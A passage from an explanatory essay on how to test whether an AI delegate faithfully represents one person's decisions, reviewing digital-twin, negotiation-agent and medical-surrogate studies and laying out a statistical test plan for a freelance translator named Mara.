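The correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose one woman rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7, and another with the same demographics rates hers at 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins given more information about each woman might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point each time, but only the twins' answers show which woman feels less in control. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

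Mara needs her delegate to distinguish the offers she would accept from the ones she would decline, not to distinguish her from other translators, so her test should compare its answers across many offers. The test also needs the right baseline. For the 62% match in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, giving every student the class's most common vote on each proposal would have been a harder standard than coin flips.

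Newer results are better, at least for opinions. In Park and colleagues' revised study, twins built from interviews and survey answers matched their own person's answers 73% of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts were closer to the generic model than to their person. The newer study used a stronger model, but none of the several models Peng and colleagues tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, clearly beat GPT-4.1. The questions may explain the difference as much as the model does. The two-hour interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions that counted towards the score, and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues' studies often covered subjects far from anything in their twins' data.

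The same interviews didn't help predict what people did with money. In five games with real payments, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger, the best-informed twins were wrong by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and using participants' own retest choices as the prediction gave 0.21. This is a poor sign for a delegate with authority to agree fees, although small games with strangers differ from job offers.

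A behavioural test can also penalise a good delegate. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to know facts their humans did not and to choose more rationally. Mara may decline an agency because she believes it still takes 90 days to pay. If the delegate knows it now takes 30 and accepts, the test records an error. The builder should therefore review the mismatches with her afterwards, giving her any facts she was missing but not telling her which answers were the delegate's.

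### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues tested how well friends can judge whether a delegate faithfully represents someone, using a version of the Turing test that they call the Personal Imitation Game. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players: the target, who is someone the judge knows and who behaves normally, and an impersonator. They discuss a problem such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the judge then picks which player is the real target.

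Ten groups of three friends played without any AI, and the judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then built an AI system to imitate one of them. It searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations and had his personality test results, his notes on his own writing style and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends and colleagues, who had known him for two to thirteen years, played without knowing that an AI was involved.

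| Players | Result |
|---|---|
| AI in the target's place, against a friend imitating him | Judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds |
| The man himself, against the AI | Judges chose the man in 13 of 20 rounds |

Coin flips could easily have produced either result. But this doesn't show that judges couldn't tell the AI from the man, because 13 out of 20 is compatible with judges who identify him anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. The system also ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now very old.

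The bigger problem is that, in the games without AI, the judges rarely mentioned values or preferences. Most groups relied on word choice, typing habits, and how organised or outgoing someone seemed. Of the seven judges who chose the AI over the man himself, five said they had relied on writing style. The topics provided little other evidence, since nobody had to make a choice that meant giving something up.

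Some of the AI's failures would matter more in a delegate. When one friend insulted its competence, it didn't react, and the friend said that the real man "would've pushed back". A delegate that sounds exactly like Mara but never pushes back will agree to low fees.

Park and colleagues provide more direct evidence that style and opinions are separate. When they replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed the participants' way of speaking, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. So a delegate can predict someone's opinions without sounding like them, and sounding like them is no reason to assume it will predict their decisions.

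*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo et al., 2025) scores such abilities separately. A model reads a person's history and must pick their real reply from four options. For social media posts, the three decoys are other users' genuine replies to similar posts. Each question is labeled with the main ability it requires, such as consistent opinions, memory or tone. The models did best on word choice and opinions, and worst on tone and memory. On one subset, GPT-5 picked the right reply 60% of the time, compared with 66% for a majority vote among human judges. Mara's builder could use the same format but label the questions by type of decision, so that a bad score for contracts would be visible even if the score for tone were good.

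### Approval of answers the person did not give

Mara's approval may be no better evidence than her friends' impressions, even though a delegate should ultimately do what she endorses, because people easily approve of statements about themselves. When Scientific American's reporter met a twin built from his own interview, it didn't sound like him, and it invented a story about falling onto a table of snacks. But when he asked what advice it would give its past self, it told him to "embrace uncertainty a bit more", which was so close to his journal entry from the day before that he had to pause. He had recently gone freelance, and the advice would have suited almost any freelancer.

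Ten of the 12 participants who helped Fell to design their own household-energy agents strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell suspects that they were influenced by the Barnum effect, the tendency to see vague, general statements as personal. People may also overvalue something because they helped to make it, which is known as the IKEA effect. When the participants and their agents answered new questions separately, the agents never chose the neutral option, although the participants sometimes did. On a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce, whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was the one in favour.

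Participants also adopted their agents' views. One participant supported making a discount energy tariff depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from sitting in front of the television. The agent instead raised the difficulties this could cause poor households. The participant then said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent had not predicted the participant's original opinion, though it may have improved it.

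In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), fifteen people in Singapore trained an AI agent to decide for them whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. For each of five imagined illnesses, they recorded their own choice before seeing the agent's. They said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (87%), but it had made the same choice as them in only 56 (75%). In the other nine of those 65 cases, the agent recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they accepted its answer.

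Even 75% is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that gave everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices the study lists, or 71%. Nobody would have known the most common answers in advance, but the comparison suggests that the agent's knowledge of each person added little.

Some of the nine may have changed their minds for good reasons. To find out, researchers could ask them again two weeks later without showing the agent's reasoning, or give some people an equally polished argument for the opposite choice. If Mara accepts whichever answer comes with a polished argument, her acceptance is no evidence that the delegate is faithful to her values.

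### Project Deal and losses nobody notices

People can also be content with a bad result because they never see the alternative. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let Claude agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Each agent had a $100 budget and instructions from an interview of less than ten minutes. It couldn't consult its human once trading began. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a later survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

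The company also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and participants didn't know which they had. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they earned $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in markets where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

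The participants didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who used each model once, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

These volunteers came from the company that makes the agents and were trading things they wanted to get rid of, so they may have been easy to please. But Mara would find it just as hard to notice a loss. If her delegate accepts $900 from a publisher that would have paid $1,100, she sees only a signed contract. To discover the $200 loss, the builder has to run the same negotiation with another agent or ask someone who knows the publisher's rates.

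One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one.

### Blinding, decoys and deciding first

Mara's approval is much better evidence if she takes a few precautions. As in her regular audits, she should write down her own decision before she sees the delegate's.

She should also choose between replies without knowing where they came from. For each test offer, the builder can show her three replies: one from her delegate, one from the same model without her record, and one from a delegate fitted to another freelance translator. A separate program should first rewrite all three in the same plain style, so that she judges the decision and the reasons rather than the voice. If the replies were equally suitable, she would pick her own delegate's for about 10 of 30 offers, and there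 would be only a 4% chance of her picking it 15 times or more.

The decoys have to be plausible. If the only decoys are a teenage gamer's, a delegate that beats them may know little more than Mara's age and job. The builder can also include some of her own earlier answers. If she rejects one in five of them as unlike her, her judgments are noisy, and she will reject some faithful answers from the delegate too.

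Whoever scores the test shouldn't know which answers are the delegate's either. Otherwise, a builder who has spent months on the delegate may forgive its mistakes more readily than the decoys'.

### What relatives know about a patient's wishes

Medicine has long relied on human delegates. When patients can't speak for themselves, a relative is often asked to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 studies of how accurately these surrogates choose. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Surrogates get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, according to Sim and colleagues.

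*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later paper, reports similar results. The median agreement across studies was 71%, but individual results ranged from 33% to 100%.

These figures need a baseline as much as the twins' do. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so surrogates who always said yes would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

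κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side says yes. Here 97.5% of the surrogates also said yes, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never above 0.18.

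Talking about the subject beforehand may not help much. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but don't clearly make them more accurate. A long interview could do the same to a delegate, so Mara's builder should check that each round of questions makes its predictions more accurate and not just more confident. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people deciding for a partner want to respect the partner's wishes but can't entirely set aside their own. They may also differ from their partner in how much risk they accept. A language model's default opinions can similarly interfere with its predictions.

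Some ethicists want software to help estimate patients' wishes. A statistical predictor would do this from facts such as age and background. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* suggests that even this might be more accurate than most relatives, and proposes a version that learns from the patient's own data. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that writing text like a patient's is a different task from predicting their medical choices. It grants that the prediction could work if the patient's record includes something relevant, such as remarks about risk or religion. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea but acknowledges that nobody has tested how such a system would weigh personal data against its general training.

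Mara can borrow an idea from this research by having her sister predict Mara's answers to some of the test offers. If the delegate predicts no better than her sister, who has never read the emails, it has made poor use of the record.

### When there is no answer to hold out

The medical studies have a gap that also affects Mara. They test surrogates on imagined illnesses because nobody can find out what an unconscious patient wants now. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* warns that illness can radically change people's preferences, so an answer given in good health may not be the right one to predict.

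Mara can say what she wants, but she has never decided whether she would translate a politician's memoirs for a year's income, so no past choice can show whether the delegate is right. She can still think the question through, and the builder can test whether the delegate predicts what she concludes.

The easiest method is delayed reflection. The delegate makes a sealed prediction of Mara's answer, and she answers after a free weekend with the contract and her accounts. Two weeks later she answers again without looking at her first reply. If her answers match, the builder can compare the prediction with them. If they differ, the matter is still open, and the delegate should get credit if it predicted that.

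The Brier score measures how accurate the delegate's probabilities are. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where accepting counts as 1 and declining as 0, and lower is better. Suppose Mara accepts the first time and declines the second. A delegate that gave a 90% chance of accepting both times scores 0.01 and then 0.81, an average of 0.41. One that expressed its uncertainty by giving 50% both times gets a better average of 0.25.

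Delay alone doesn't ensure that Mara reflects, since she may spend the weekend gardening and answer on impulse on Sunday night. Real offers also expire, so most test cases have to be imaginary, and people don't always do what they say they would.

Structured deliberation makes sure that Mara does the thinking. A fellow translator, rather than the delegate, gives her the facts and the best case for each answer. She questions both cases, sleeps on it, and records a verdict with her reasons. She hears the argument for accepting first in half of the cases and the argument for declining first in the other half. If her verdicts tend to follow the order, the procedure is producing them, and the builder shouldn't score the delegate against them.

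This is probably the best available test, because it comes closest to informed and unpressured thought. It still can't reveal a preference that existed beforehand. A different adviser might have led her to a different verdict, and a delegate can't be blamed for failing to predict which adviser she would meet. The builder can check how much the adviser matters by repeating a few cases with a different adviser and new offers that raise the same conflict.

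Measuring later regret tests the delegate on real decisions. Three months after the delegate accepts a job, Mara can say whether she would accept it again. But her answer will depend partly on luck. If the memoir sells well, she may be pleased with a decision that was reckless, and she can't know what would have happened if she had declined. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that only a minority of patients regret their treatment and that hindsight affects what survivors report. A low regret rate may therefore mean only that people get used to what happened.

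Two comparisons make regret more useful. After reminding Mara what was known at the time of each decision, the builder can check whether she regrets the delegate's decisions more often than her own. With her consent, the builder could also flip a coin to settle some of the low-stakes offers she finds impossible to decide. If she regretted the coin-flip decisions no more often than the delegate's, the delegate would be adding only speed. But to detect a fall in regret from 35% to 20%, the builder would need about 140 offers in each group. A company could collect them from many consenting users, but Mara alone would need years, so her regret is more useful as a warning about particular decisions than as a score.

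### How many cases are enough

A short run of successes is weak evidence that a delegate is faithful. A delegate with a true error rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of getting 10 out of 10 test cases right, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. So after 10 successes, we can't rule out an error rate of about 26% by the usual 95% confidence standard.

In general, after n cases without an error, the highest error rate that remains plausible is

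1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake. The cases also have to be different enough to count separately, since 300 copies of one contract with the client's name changed would be closer to a single case.

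Mara doesn't have time to judge 300 offers, but software can test whether the delegate respects her firm limits. If she never works in August, the software can generate 300 varied offers that would require August work and check whether the delegate accepts any. Her time is better spent on questions only she can answer.

### A test plan for Mara

The whole plan takes about three months, during which Mara answers her real offers herself.

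1. **Set the pass marks.** She decides what results would satisfy her before she sees any.
2. **Run in parallel.** The delegate seals its answer to each real offer, and the builder compares it with hers. These are the most realistic cases, but there may be only a dozen.
3. **Write new offers.** A fellow translator writes 100 offers, of which 50 are routine and 50 are unlike anything in the record. Mara accepts or declines each one, and answers 40 of them again two weeks later.
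4. **Add the baselines.** The same model without her record answers all 100, and her sister predicts 30.
5. **Compare blind.** Mara chooses between three unlabelled replies in 30 rounds.
6. **Attack the limits.** Software generates 300 offers that each break one of her rules, some of them deep in the contract.
7. **Check the money.** The delegate and another agent negotiate the same ten mock jobs, and a colleague who doesn't know which is which compares the terms.
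8. **Test undecided matters.** The delegate predicts her verdicts on 20 hard offers. She deliberates on each with an adviser, then gives her verdict again two weeks later.

Some of the results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Mara agrees with her earlier answers | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Always accepting matches her | 64 of 100 |
| The model without her record matches her | 70 of 100 |
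| The delegate matches her | 78 of 100 |
| She picks the delegate's reply blind | 16 of 30 |
| The delegate keeps to her limits | 299 of 300 |
| Her two verdicts on a hard offer agree | 12 of 20 |
| The delegate predicted those 12 verdicts | 7 of 12 |

The delegate's normalised accuracy is 92% (78 / 85), but it closes only about half of the gap between the model without her record and her own consistency (8 of 15 points). Even that 8-point lead is uncertain. Suppose the two models gave different yes-or-no answers to 20 of the 100 offers, with the delegate right on 14 and the other model right on 6. If each model were equally likely to be right on those offers, the delegate would still get at least 14 of them right 6% of the time.

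The builder can settle this with little effort by finding 30 more offers on which the two models disagree and asking Mara about only those. If the delegate is right on 21 of them, its total is 35 out of 50, which coin flips would reach about once in 300 attempts. These extra offers show whether the record helps, but they shouldn't count towards the delegate's overall accuracy, because the builder picked them for the models' disagreement.

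The average of 78 can also combine very different scores on routine and unfamiliar offers. If the delegate matched Mara on 46 of the 50 routine offers and 32 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, it may be ready to answer routine offers but should ask her about unfamiliar ones. The blind comparison suggests that it has learned something about her, since the chance of her picking its replies at least 16 times by luck is only 2%.

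One broken limit in 300 is worrying because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. The builder should read the failed case before doing anything else. If the delegate missed an August deadline on page 40 of a contract, a program that checks every date before the delegate signs will help more than further training.

The results for the hard offers are the least reassuring. The delegate predicted 7 of 12 verdicts correctly, about what guessing would achieve, though 12 cases are too few to show that it was only guessing. Its predictions for the other eight offers are more informative because Mara changed her answer on those. If it was at least 90% sure about six of them, it can't tell when she is undecided, and she shouldn't let it decide such matters by itself, however well it handles manuals.

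All this would take Mara about 17 hours, assuming two minutes for each written offer and half an hour for each deliberation. The 20 hard offers would take 10 of those hours. Mara puts off her inbox, so she may not finish. If she does only part of the work, she can start with the routine offers and the automated check of her limits, and leave the hard offers until she wants the delegate to decide offers like these.
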